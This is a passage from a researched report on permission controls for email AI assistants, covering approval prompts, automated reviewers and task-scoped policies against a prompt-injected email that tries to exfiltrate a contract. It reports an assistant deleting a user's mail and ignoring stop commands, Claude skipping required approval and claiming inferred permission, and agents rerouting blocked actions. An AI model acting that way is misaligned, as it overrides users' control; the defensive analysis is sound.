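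Developers can avoid the directories because both companies let users add unreviewed connectors. This limits the platforms' power, and a connector rejected from the directory can still reach a mailbox if someone persuades the user to add it by hand.

Users may trust a listing too much. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Connector verification* described Verified connectors as reviewed "for quality and security". The current wording is more modest, but the directory still shows a tick beside the connector's name, which many users will probably take as a sign that it is safe. Before users add a Community connector, Claude reminds them that Anthropic hasn't reviewed it in depth. However, the developer of a Verified connector can change its tools after review as easily as the developer of a Community connector can.

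## Should the assistant ask before each action?

Store review can't catch an email that a stranger sends later, but the user might if the application asks before sending the contract. A permission that the user grants or refuses while the task is running is called a runtime permission. A phone app needs only a few, as Wu and colleagues note, but an assistant may need many for a single request.

### Allow, ask or block

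In 2026 Claude became able to send mail through Gmail. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* describes three settings for each Gmail tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Block". By default, tools that only read mail ran without approval, while tools that write or delete needed it. With these defaults, Claude could read all 40 messages in the inbox example without interrupting the user, but would have to ask before emailing the contract.

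Amazon Quick, a workplace assistant, has similar levels in the preview of its desktop version. According to AWS's *AI and agent security in Amazon Quick*, the user can set each system tool to "Full Access", "Read Only" or "Ask Each Time", with separate settings for different operations. In the web version, by contrast, actions that a user triggers run immediately, and automated workflows run unattended unless the company adds an approval step.

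Some products also offer automatic review, in which a model decides whether an action can go ahead. In its guide to Claude's browser extension, Anthropic describes three modes:

| Mode | What happens before an action |
|---|---|
| Manual | The user allows or denies it |
| Auto | An automated check allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user |
| Skip | Nothing checks it |

These modes can change what the settings for individual tools mean. *2.2 Modes and Governance*, a training page that Anthropic didn't publish, says that in Auto mode the model decides whether a "Needs approval" tool may write or delete, and that in Skip mode the tool runs without approval. If this is right, "Blocked" is the only setting that means the same thing in all three modes.

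### Telling the assistant to ask first

A user can also tell the assistant to check before doing anything. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source assistant to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* identifies the assistant as OpenClaw and the researcher as Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta's Superintelligence Lab.

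Yue's instruction was text in the model's input, so it worked only as long as the model followed it. If code enforces the approval, the application holds the call to delete a message until the user clicks a button, however often the model repeats the call. A stop button should likewise prevent the application from running any more calls.

The difference matters even more when there is an attacker. The stranger could claim in the email that the user has already approved sending the contract. A model might act on this claim, but it would not affect code that waits for the user's click.

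### Who approves under "Needs approval"?

When Michael and Roesner tested Claude in late May and early June 2026, it didn't always ask for approval where a user would probably expect it to. With "Needs approval" selected for creating drafts, Claude created an email draft without asking. The browser's log recorded that the call required no approval. When they asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from their request.

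A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the log shows that the application didn't require a click. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. A draft does little harm because it stays in the mailbox. But the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no way to require approval for each draft.

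It isn't clear whether Anthropic fixed this behaviour, but it has since changed the default. In late October, Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* still said that each action Claude took required the user's explicit approval by default. That month, Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By late November, Anthropic was promising approval only for sessions "outside Auto mode", and warned that the automated check can miss risky actions.

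Many paying users therefore now get, by default, something like the model approval that Michael and Roesner found under "Needs approval", though Anthropic now discloses it. Users who want to approve every email themselves have to switch to Manual or, if the option is available, choose "Always ask" for the email tool.

### What the 21 proposals lack

Michael and Roesner also surveyed 21 systems proposed between 2024 and 2026 that let individual users influence an assistant's permissions. Eight came from peer-reviewed papers and 12 from preprints, and one was an open-source project. They classified each system by how it handles three steps:

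| Step | Options, from least user control to most |
|---|---|
| The user states a policy | Not at all; in plain language; with security labels; from a fixed menu; as structured rules; as any program |
| The system turns this into a policy it can apply | No user input; a model predicts it; a model translates the user's words; ordinary code translates them; the system uses the user's policy exactly |
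| Something checks each action | Nothing; the tool's provider; a model; code that a model writes for each request; code that a model writes once from the policy; ordinary code; the user |

Michael and Roesner checked 21 systems for three qualities in particular. Twelve systems require little effort from the user, for example by accepting rules in plain language. Eleven express policies formally, in a logic or typed language that gives each rule a precise meaning. Twelve enforce policies deterministically. Michael and Roesner conclude that no system has all three qualities.

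The paper's lists suggest a possible exception. A system called FORGE appears in all three groups, which means users write its rules in plain language, the system expresses them formally, and ordinary code enforces them. This combination is rare. The lists could be wrong about FORGE, or it could have a weakness that the paper doesn't describe.

A user can write "Don't send anything confidential outside the company" in seconds, but someone or something has to decide what counts as confidential. A model may misread the rule, and users who apply it themselves have to learn the names and inputs of tools. Asking the user about each action avoids both problems but takes effort every time. Some proposals try to narrow permissions to one task or track where data goes, which could reduce the number of questions.

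Michael and Roesner count a decision by the user as deterministic enforcement because no model is involved. The application will carry out the user's choice every time, but a tired user may approve an email on Friday that they would have refused on Monday.

Michael and Roesner tried five commercial assistants: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. Codex offered automatic review, but users had to turn it on for all tools in a session or none. Claude Cowork works with files on the user's computer. If the user let it delete files in a session, that session kept the permission even after the user started a new task, although the prompt suggested that it wouldn't.

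The researchers conclude that users of these products often have to choose between constant prompts and a model whose decisions they can't easily see or control. Products change quickly, as Claude's new default shows, so details from early summer may be out of date. Few of the academic proposals are ready for ordinary users. None includes a proof that the code enforcing its policy is correct, and six don't specify the kind of attacker they are meant to stop.

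### How often people refuse

In August 2026, Yan tested whether people protect themselves better by approving each action or by setting rules in advance. The 113 participants lived in the United States and didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The user's requests called for 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

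One group approved or denied every action. In another, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It allowed eight and referred ten to the user, and those ten included all seven unrequested actions. The last group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

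| | Approve every action | Automatic review | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was 14.5 points lower than with automatic review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Rules didn't reliably save time over approving each action, because writing them took up some of the time saved by answering fewer prompts. The saving might grow over weeks of use.

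The rules failed mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which postponed the decision until the assistant tried to act. Most of the unrequested actions therefore reached them as prompts, and they approved 133 of those 199. Only 15 unrequested actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked both unrequested actions without blocking any requested one. Their choice was understandable because they couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule.

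The result for the automatic review group is more worrying. The model referred every unrequested action to the user, but users approved 46% of them, so recognising a suspicious action is not enough to prevent it.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which most people did. Even excluding that call, people who were asked about every action approved 32% of the remaining unrequested actions, and people who set rules approved 61% of the ones they saw. The simulation used no real money or accounts, which may have made people less careful, although with only 18 actions they had little time to grow tired. None of the actions came from an attacker.

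Assignment also wasn't fully random, since Yan recruited extra people only for the group that set rules, but the result was similar in the original sample. The study can't separate the effect of writing rules from the other differences between the groups. It therefore doesn't prove that writing a rule makes people careless, though it does suggest that "ask" is a weaker choice than it looks.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding assistant for software developers, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve most of them. To measure attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

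Fatigue seems to be part of the explanation. Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%. Even 17% is low, which means many testers weren't reading the prompts at the start either, much like the phone users in Felt and colleagues' study. The testers were working in a practice environment and might have been more careful with their own files.

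Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, probably because supervising the assistant was their whole task and each prompt described the action in plain language. The testers were trying to finish a coding job. Someone using an assistant to clear their inbox is more like the testers.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. They may reject plans because they dislike the approach rather than because they have spotted a danger. Still, people seem more willing to object when asked one substantial question than when asked 50 small ones.

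### Letting a model answer

If people approve nearly everything, a model might be better at catching dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment, Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that Auto mode had allowed. Requiring both to approve would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, and people would still have had to answer all those prompts.

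These are the company's own figures, which it published to justify a new default, and they come from shell commands. A command that wipes a database often looks dangerous by itself, but an email with a contract attached looks the same whether it goes to the user's lawyer or to a thief. To judge the email, a reviewer needs to know what the user asked for and where the address came from. Anthropic says the check considers whether actions match the user's intent, but the 89% figure doesn't measure how well this works for email.

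Tests with actual prompt injection are closer to the inbox example. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in Auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average when the same models ran without the check, so the test is weak evidence of how much the check adds. The attacks had also been tuned against an older Claude model, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

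In another test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted attacks designed to find the reviewer's weak points. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic points out that real traffic contains far fewer such attacks. However, a targeted attacker would send this kind.

According to an Anthropic engineering post, most actions in Claude Code never reach the reviewer. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, are on a list of tools that run automatically. This keeps the assistant fast, but the check comes only after the model has read the private data. If an email assistant worked the same way, protecting a contract in the inbox would depend entirely on the check before sending.

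When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way to do the job. This helps if Claude chose a clumsy method for a legitimate task, but if a hostile email caused the blocked action, it gives the attacker another try. For instance, after the reviewer stops the model from emailing the contract, the model might save it in the shared folder instead. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

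A model can also apply rules the user has written. Yan built a program that labels tools by their consequences, so that a rule such as "never delete" applies across services. When tool descriptions weren't written to deceive it, the program failed to block 14% of the tools that a "never" rule covered. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%, but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7% of the tools that the rule didn't cover. Yan considers the program too unreliable to be a security boundary by itself.

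### Predicting what the user would say

Wu and colleagues tried to predict each user's answer so that the assistant could ask less often. They asked 205 people what data they would let an assistant share in scenarios from areas such as health, finance and entertainment. Their system then predicted each person's decisions by combining a language model, which used the person's earlier choices, with a second program, which used the choices of people with similar preferences.

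The predictions were right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy was 66.9% without any record of the person's earlier decisions, and 94.4% when the system acted only on high-confidence predictions.

It is less clear how many decisions the confident predictions cover. In their introduction, Wu and colleagues write that the stricter threshold makes them "compromise on making predictions for 74.1% of the data". The most natural reading is that the system makes no prediction for those cases, but the phrase could also mean that it still covers 74.1%. The consequences for the user are quite different:

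| Out of 100 decisions | If 74.1% go to the user | If 74.1% are automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Made automatically | 26 | 74 |
| Wrong among these | 1 to 2 | About 4 |
| Left for the user | 74 | 26 |

On the first reading, the system avoids only a quarter of the prompts. On the second, it avoids most of them, but for someone with 100 such decisions a week, it would get about four wrong. Some of these errors would be unnecessary refusals, which are a nuisance. In other cases, the system would share data the user wanted to keep private, and the user might never find out.

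Accuracy here means agreement with what people chose, and Wu and colleagues found that participants often granted too much access or too little. A system that learns from someone who approves everything will learn to approve everything. The system being tested also predicts decisions about sharing data, so it wouldn't directly settle whether the assistant should delete a message or accept a meeting.

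The assistant can also turn one decision into a rule for later ones. In July 2026, Brigham and colleagues released Janus, a test environment for comparing several ways of involving users in permissions. According to Yan, it includes an assistant that makes such rules, and tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit the next. For example, the assistant could turn approval of one email to the law firm into a rule that allows it to send the firm any attachment. Narrower rules are safer, but the assistant has to ask more often. Tests with simulated users also can't show whether real people would notice when a rule was too broad.

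### The approved action and the one that runs

An approval gives little protection if the application then does something other than what it showed. Anthropic's experiment with testers shows that such a mismatch is technically easy to create. To keep the test safe, Anthropic changed only the text of the approval prompt, so the dangerous command never ran, even when a tester approved it. A faulty or malicious application could instead show a harmless action and run a harmful one.

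Zhang and Wang surveyed 18 web assistants and found that these can receive broader permission than users approve on screen (cited in Michael and Roesner). For example, when Claude Cowork asks for permission to delete files, the user thinks they are approving it for one task, but the permission still applies whenever they reopen that session.

The application should build the approval prompt from the exact call it is about to run, so that the user approves the action that will actually happen. It can hold the tool's name, the recipient and the text fixed while the user decides, and ask again if any of them changes. Attachments should be held fixed too. If the email links to a shared document, someone could edit the document after the user approves the email, which the application can avoid by sending a fixed copy instead.

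Even a faithful prompt can't reveal what a malicious connector, such as the Postmark copy, does after it receives the call.

### What would stop the contract?

The case for prompts is that, unlike the other gates, they draw on the user's knowledge of who should receive the contract. Prompts also let people keep a powerful tool without giving the assistant free use of it. The studies suggest that prompts work only when they are few and the user can see at a glance what is wrong.

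Suppose the assistant opens each of the 40 messages separately and saves eight invoices, and the application asks before every action. The user will have answered 48 prompts before the contract comes up. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each action, so 48 prompts would take more than six minutes, and Anthropic's testers refused few dangerous commands by that stage. If the application lets the assistant read mail and save invoices in the chosen folder without asking, the email to the stranger could be the only prompt.

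A prompt that asks "Allow the assistant to send an email?" would still probably fail, because people approve such things all the time. It should show:

- the full address, with a note that the user has never written to it
- the name of the contract and the folder it came from, with a way to open it
- the complete text of the email
- the message in which the address first appeared, and who sent that message
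- the user's original request, which was to summarise messages and file invoices

The most important details in a permission prompt are whether the user asked for the email and who supplied the address. A stranger can invent a plausible reason for needing a contract, but the prompt lets the user see that they never asked for the email and that the address came from an unknown sender. The user can then decide whether the stranger may choose the recipient, a decision they weren't asked to make when they connected the mailbox.

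Ordinary code should fill in the details of the approval prompt, including where the recipient's address came from. If the model writes them, a stranger's message can influence the wording, and the user may read that the assistant is "sending the requested document to counsel". Code can find the source of the address by searching the messages, though an attacker could make this harder by splitting the address into pieces for the model to join. If the search finds no match, the prompt should list the source as unknown.

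None of these studies tested a prompt like this one, so it is hard to say how many people would refuse the email. The prompt would help less if the attacker had taken over a colleague's account, since the address and sender would both look familiar. Prompts also can't stop attacks that don't need the user's approval, such as EchoLeak or a false bank account number in a summary.

If the assistant tries to save the contract in the shared folder, the prompt should list everyone who can open the folder, including people outside the company. If the user refuses to approve the email, the application should stop the task, or at least remove the stranger's message before continuing, so that the message doesn't lead the model to deliver the contract another way.

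## Can permissions be limited to the task at hand?

Approval prompts protect the contract only if the user reads them. The application could instead determine that summarising messages and filing invoices doesn't require sending mail, and block the email without asking. This approach uses task-scoped permissions, which the application derives from one request and withdraws when the request is finished.

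Models don't reliably limit themselves to the access a task needs, even without an attacker. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which six of 11 assistants chose a tool with more access than necessary in over 30% of cases. The frameworks that developers use to build assistants may not limit them either. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common frameworks, found that they control which tools a model can call but don't, by default, check whether each call is authorised.

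### A policy for the inbox

Limiting an assistant to its task takes four steps:

1. Before the model reads any mail, documents or web pages, the application works out what access the request needs.
2. It writes this down as a policy, a list of rules that ordinary code can apply.
3. Code outside the model checks every tool call against the policy and blocks any call that the policy doesn't allow.
4. If the task turns out to need more access, the application refuses it, asks the user, or follows a rule set in advance.

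A stranger's message can't influence a policy written before the model reads it. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) uses this approach for a coding assistant. The application sets a limit on the assistant's access for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. If the assistant hands part of the job to a second assistant, the second one's access must fall within that limit.

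A policy for the inbox example could be very short:

```
allow   read_message     when message is one of m01 to m40
allow   save_attachment  when message is one of m01 to m40
                         and folder is "Invoices"
forbid  send_mail
block everything else
```

The application can get the 40 message identifiers by asking the mail server which messages are unread, without showing their text to a model. A message that arrives later isn't on the list. The tool `save_attachment` copies an attachment unchanged. It replaces the more general "save a file", which could write any text into the shared folder.

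*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules of this kind. Its "forbid" rules take priority, so the third line would still block sending if someone later added a rule that allowed it.

Suppose the stranger's message is m17, and the model follows its instructions as well as it can:

| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| Search the document store for the contract | Blocked, because no rule allows it |
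| Read an old email with the contract attached | Blocked, because the email isn't one of the 40 |
| Send mail to the stranger | Blocked, because the policy forbids sending |
| Save the old email's attachment in the shared folder | Blocked, because the email isn't one of the 40 |
| Save the invoice attached to m08 | Allowed |

The contract is safe even though the attack on the model succeeded. But if one of the 40 messages has a payslip attached, the stranger could still get the assistant to file it in the shared folder. The stranger could also get the assistant to file a fake invoice or put a false bank account number in the summary. If the application displays images in replies, data could leak without a tool call, as in EchoLeak. Shi and colleagues say that Progent doesn't cover attacks that stay within the access a task needs, or attacks on the text of a reply.

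The mail provider can't enforce the list of messages, because its scopes cover the whole mailbox. *OAuthHub* examined 11 apps that use Google accounts and concluded that coarse scopes make apps fetch raw data and filter it themselves. An inbox assistant would have to do the same, so its application would still hold a token for all the user's mail.

A policy can also be narrower than this one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limiting how much data a tool returns and removing sensitive fields. The application might strip account numbers from messages that the user only wants summarised. It can also withdraw access before the task ends. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes checking each call from removing a permission after its last use, because an assistant can pass every check while holding permissions it no longer needs. Once the model has read all 40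 messages, the application could withdraw `read_message` and leave only the permission to file them.

### Three ways to write the rules

Researchers have built several systems that limit an assistant's access automatically. AC4A (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the user's data, while Progent attaches them to tools and their inputs. MiniScope (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) selects from the OAuth scopes that services already offer.

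| | AC4A | Progent | MiniScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the policy | A resource and an action, such as reading June's calendar | Rules that allow or forbid a tool with certain inputs | A set of OAuth scopes |
| Who writes it | The user, sometimes from a model's draft | A model, from the user's request | A solver, from the assistant's plan, with the user's approval |
| Test set | Two demonstrations, a game and a flight booking | AgentDojo and ASB, two collections of simulated tasks and attacks | About 2,600 synthetic requests for ten real services |
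| Attack success | Not measured | AgentDojo: 39.9% without Progent, 1.0% with it. ASB: 70.3% without, 3.9% with | Not measured |
| Tasks completed | Not measured | About as many as without it | Not measured |

**Resources.** With AC4A, a calendar's developer arranges its contents as a tree, in which years contain months and months contain days. The developer also defines actions, such as reading, creating and changing events. When the assistant makes a call, the developer's code calculates what permissions it needs, and AC4A subtracts what the user has granted:

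remaining need = needed access − granted access

AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted from those a call needs, and allows the call only if nothing remains. If the assistant asks for events from 1 January to 15 February and the user has granated access only to January, the first half of February remains, so AC4A blocks the call. It does this calculation separately for each action, so permission to read events can't be used to create one.

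In AC4A, one permission covers every tool that reaches the same data, whereas Progent needs a rule for each tool. But AC4A depends on developers to describe their services correctly. If the code for a calendar tool reports that a call needs only January when it also reads February, AC4A will allow the call with permission for January alone. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining these descriptions the most significant practical limitation of their system.

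The researchers tested AC4A on a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. After the user granted read access to the calendar for June 2026, AC4A blocked attempts to read July and to create an event on 29 June. The test shows that enforcement works in cases the researchers chose, but it doesn't measure how often a real attacker would succeed.

AC4A's permissions also last until someone removes them, so they aren't fully limited to the task. Sharma and Grossman give the example of a user who lets the assistant change an event on one date. The assistant could later use the same permission to delete another event on that date.

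When AC4A blocks a call, it can ask the user for the missing permission, look for another way to do the job, or have a model draft the permission for the user to approve. In a fourth mode, called YOLO, a model grants the permission without asking the user. Sharma and Grossman say this mode provides no security beyond keeping a log.

**Tools and inputs.** Progent gives a model the user's request and a list of tools, and the model writes the first policy. After a tool returns its result, a model can propose a new policy. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, then checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one blocked. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

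A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The assistant's permissions can shrink automatically but can't grow without approval. The solver's check doesn't depend on why the model proposed a change, so a stranger can't use a persuasive argument to pass off a wider policy as a narrower one.

AgentDojo covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, with hostile instructions hidden in the data that the assistant reads. Progent held attack success there to 1.0%, which is impressive because Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user. The first policy, without any updates, reduced attack success to 2.5%. They also tried attacks written specifically against Progent, including some that told the model to widen the policy, but these raised the success rate only slightly.

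These results apply mainly to harmful actions. On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues let the assistant use all non-sensitive read-only tools, so the test shows little about how well Progent limits reading. Most of the tests also used GPT-4o, an older model that is easy to mislead. Against Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of the attacks succeeded without Progent, and 0.5% succeeded with it.

Manual review of the policies reduced attack success to 0%, but Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer would always reject an attacker's address and never allow unrestricted payments. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command, which suggests that real users would do worse.

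**Scopes.** MiniScope asks the assistant for a plan of the tool calls it wants to make, then finds the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan. For each scope *v*, let *x*ᵥ be 1 if MiniScope selects it and 0 if not. The cost *c*ᵥ is the number of different operations the scope permits. MiniScope solves this problem:

minimise Σ *c*ᵥ*x*ᵥ, with at least one selected scope permitting each call in the plan

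This is an integer program, because each *x*ᵥ has to be a whole number. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a worse answer. For two calls, the narrowest scopes might permit ten operations each, when a single scope that permits 15 would cover both. The problem is common in Google Calendar, where 24 of the 37 operations can be authorised by more than one branch of the permission hierarchy.

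Counting operations is a crude measure of danger, since deleting a message counts the same as reading one. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute another measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that there may also be several smallest sets, none of which contains another. One set might let the assistant read more mail, while another lets it change a few settings. The solver will pick one, but the user might have preferred the other.

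In 2025, Zhu and colleagues used MiniScope to audit connectors in ChatGPT and Claude, and found six that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes permitting 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra access let the connector change and delete mail, although ChatGPT described it as read-only.

The model that writes the plan may already have read a hostile message. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks the assistant to reply to an invitation, and the invitation contains an instruction to delete the email afterwards. The new plan needs permission to delete mail, so MiniScope asks the user, who can refuse. In the inbox example, the stranger's message would similarly cause MiniScope to ask for permission to send mail.

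But MiniScope doesn't check the recipient. If the user had already allowed sending for that session, perhaps to answer a colleague, the assistant could send the contract to the stranger without another prompt. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope can't stop attacks within an approved scope. They chose broad permissions to reduce the number of prompts. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate was still 18% to 60%, depending on the user's habits.

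### When the task is inside an email

Suppose the user writes "do what Anna's email asks". The application can't list the necessary permissions in advance because they depend on an email that the model hasn't read. A safe first policy would allow the assistant to find and read Anna's email, and nothing else.

Anna might ask for the contract to go to an outside law firm. The assistant would then need to read the contract and send it to an address that the user never mentioned. The stranger's message required almost the same permissions. The user has named Anna as someone whose instructions count, but the new permissions still have to come from the text of an email.

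Shi and colleagues use a very similar task to explain Progent. The user asks the assistant to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy allows only a search for Alice's email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack. The model proposes a wider policy, which needs approval.
3. The assistant looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the policy so that messages can go only to that name. This takes effect automatically.
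4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If the model proposes permission to send mail, that also needs approval.

In both step 2 and step 4, the solver reports that the policy would grow, but it can't determine that the user wants only the first expansion. Alice's task fails if the application refuses every expansion, but if it accepts every expansion, the attacker's instruction may succeed whenever the model proposes the permission that instruction needs.

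Asking the user is more promising than it was when every action needed approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of Progent's policy updates were expansions, so a user asked to approve only expansions would see few prompts. That figure would probably be higher for someone who often delegates tasks by email, because many AgentDojo tasks state their goals clearly in the request, as Shi and colleagues note.

A company could also limit the permissions that Anna's email can give the assistant. It might allow only documents that Anna can already open, and only recipients inside the company. This resembles David C's recommendation that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An email from a stranger would then give the assistant no permissions. But the assistant couldn't send the contract to the law firm, and an attacker who took over Anna's account would still get a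 good deal of access.

### One policy for every task

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, try to avoid writing a new policy for each task. For every tool call, a model answers five questions with answers from a fixed list:

- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the request clear?
- Could the action do irreversible harm or disclose private data?
- Does the tool serve the user's goal?
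- Does the request justify the call's inputs?

For every task, code applies the same rules to the model's answers and blocks the call if an answer is missing or invalid. In the inbox example, the model should answer that sending mail doesn't serve the user's goal and that nothing in the request justifies the stranger's address. Two of the questions depend only on the user's request, so the stranger's message can't affect their answers.

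Ma and colleagues tested this on 97 tasks from AgentDojo and 60 from AgentDyn. The AgentDyn tasks are more open-ended, and instructions from third parties are sometimes useful in them, as in Anna's email. Combining the tasks with different attacks produced 7,545 cases for each of the two main models. With Qwen3-235B, MetaPermit reduced attack success from 26.5% to zero. With MiniMax-M2.7, the benchmark's checker recorded a fall from 2.9% to 0.08%, but Ma and colleagues examined the six attacks it had counted as successful and found that the assistant had not carried out any of them.

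The cost was much higher on some tasks than on others. The table gives the share of tasks completed while under attack, without a defence and with MetaPermit:

| Tasks | Qwen3-235B | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Mail, calendars and files (AgentDojo) | 65% → 77% | 83% → 82% |
| Shopping (AgentDyn) | 45% → 9% | 31% → 17% |
| Daily life (AgentDyn) | 61% → 15% | 55% → 36% |
| GitHub (AgentDyn) | 69% → 19% | 54% → 30% |

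MetaPermit scales in that nobody had to write new rules for the additional tasks. On ordinary office work it barely lowered the assistant's success rate, and with Qwen it raised it. But on the open-ended tasks it caused the assistant to fail at many, and sometimes most, of the tasks it could complete without a defence. Two rival defences did even worse on these tasks, so the problem isn't unique to MetaPermit. An assistant that can't act on instructions it finds while working will often fail when the task depends on them.

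Ma and colleagues argue that AC4A's predefined permissions can't keep up with open-ended requests, but they didn't test AC4A or Progent. The results for the four systems therefore can't be used to rank them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says the field has no agreed criteria, and recommends measuring wrongly blocked calls, delays and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented.

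### Data that belongs in one setting and not another

A policy can allow the right tools and still let data reach the wrong people. Under contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, a flow of data is proper when it fits the norms of its setting. A patient expects a doctor to pass a diagnosis to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. The diagnosis is equally private in both cases, so an assistant couldn't use a "confidential" label to decide which message to send.

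The theory explains what went wrong when Shane Mac's assistant posted his bank balances in a company Slack channel. A policy that allowed posting to that channel would not have prevented the leak, but a check on whether colleagues should see someone's household finances might have.

AirGapAgent (Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2024) applies contextual integrity to AI assistants. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, a model selects the personal data that the task needs, and the assistant receives only that data. For the inbox request, the contract should never reach the assistant, so it couldn't leak it. Shi and colleagues point out that AirGapAgent limits access to data but doesn't control other harmful behaviour, such as deleting messages.

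An assistant could also share only part of the data. *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging each request by the people involved, their relationship, the setting and the relevant norms. For example, a senior manager who asked for a summary of a financial report would get detailed figures, while a junior analyst would get an overview without client names. The paper reports no experiments. Norms differ between companies and families, and people disagree about them, so it would be hard to write rules that cover every case.

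### Can a model be trusted to write the policy?

Most of these systems rely on a model. Progent's model writes rules, MetaPermit's answers questions, and AirGapAgent's selects data. The main objection is that these models can make mistakes or be misled, just like the model they are supposed to restrain.

Models make mistakes when they choose permissions. Zhu and colleagues gave several models a plan and a description of the available scopes, and asked them for the smallest set of scopes that would suffice. The best commercial models matched MiniScope's solver 70% to 83% of the time, and open models 20% to 34%. Many of the wrong answers granted too much access. Models can also be inconsistent. When Ma and colleagues submitted each of 50 tool calls to MetaPermit 20 times, it reached the same decision every time for 42% of the calls. A model that simply answered "allow" or "deny" was that consistent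 for 32%.

One reply is that the model writes the policy before it sees anything from the attacker, so although it might misunderstand the user, a stranger can't cause the misunderstanding. Attacks on Progent succeeded 2.5% of the time with the first policy alone, which suggests that this separation provides most of the protection. But it depends on the user's request containing no text from an attacker. A user who pastes a customer's message into the request also pastes in any instructions it contains. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated request could lead to a broader policy than the user intended, and that even an honest request can be ambiguous.

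The policy is no longer separate from the content the model reads once the model uses that content to update it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could make Progent relax its restrictions, and that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies. Progent's solver now identifies any such relaxation, but someone still has to reject it.

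Another response is to limit the harm the model's mistakes can do. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines a model's assessment of the task with fixed limits for each role and a list of forbidden combinations of permissions. A company could bar its invoice assistant from ever sending email outside the company, whatever the task seems to need. Progent also lets companies set general rules that a task's policy can't override. People have to write these rules, but one set can serve thousands of tasks.

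Task-scoped permissions cannot guarantee safety, because code can guarantee that the assistant follows the policy but not that the policy matches what the user wanted. This limitation is a weaker argument against using such permissions at all. If the policy can only remove access granted at installation, even the worst policy gives the assistant no more access than it would have had anyway. The user could still end up worse off by trusting the policy enough to turn off approval prompts.

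## Can permissions follow the data?

If the user asks the assistant to send a contract to a law firm, the task's policy has to let it read contracts and send mail. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they also let the assistant send the contract to a stranger. To allow the email to the law firm but block the one to a stranger without a list of approved recipients, the application would need to know who may read the contract and who supplied the address.

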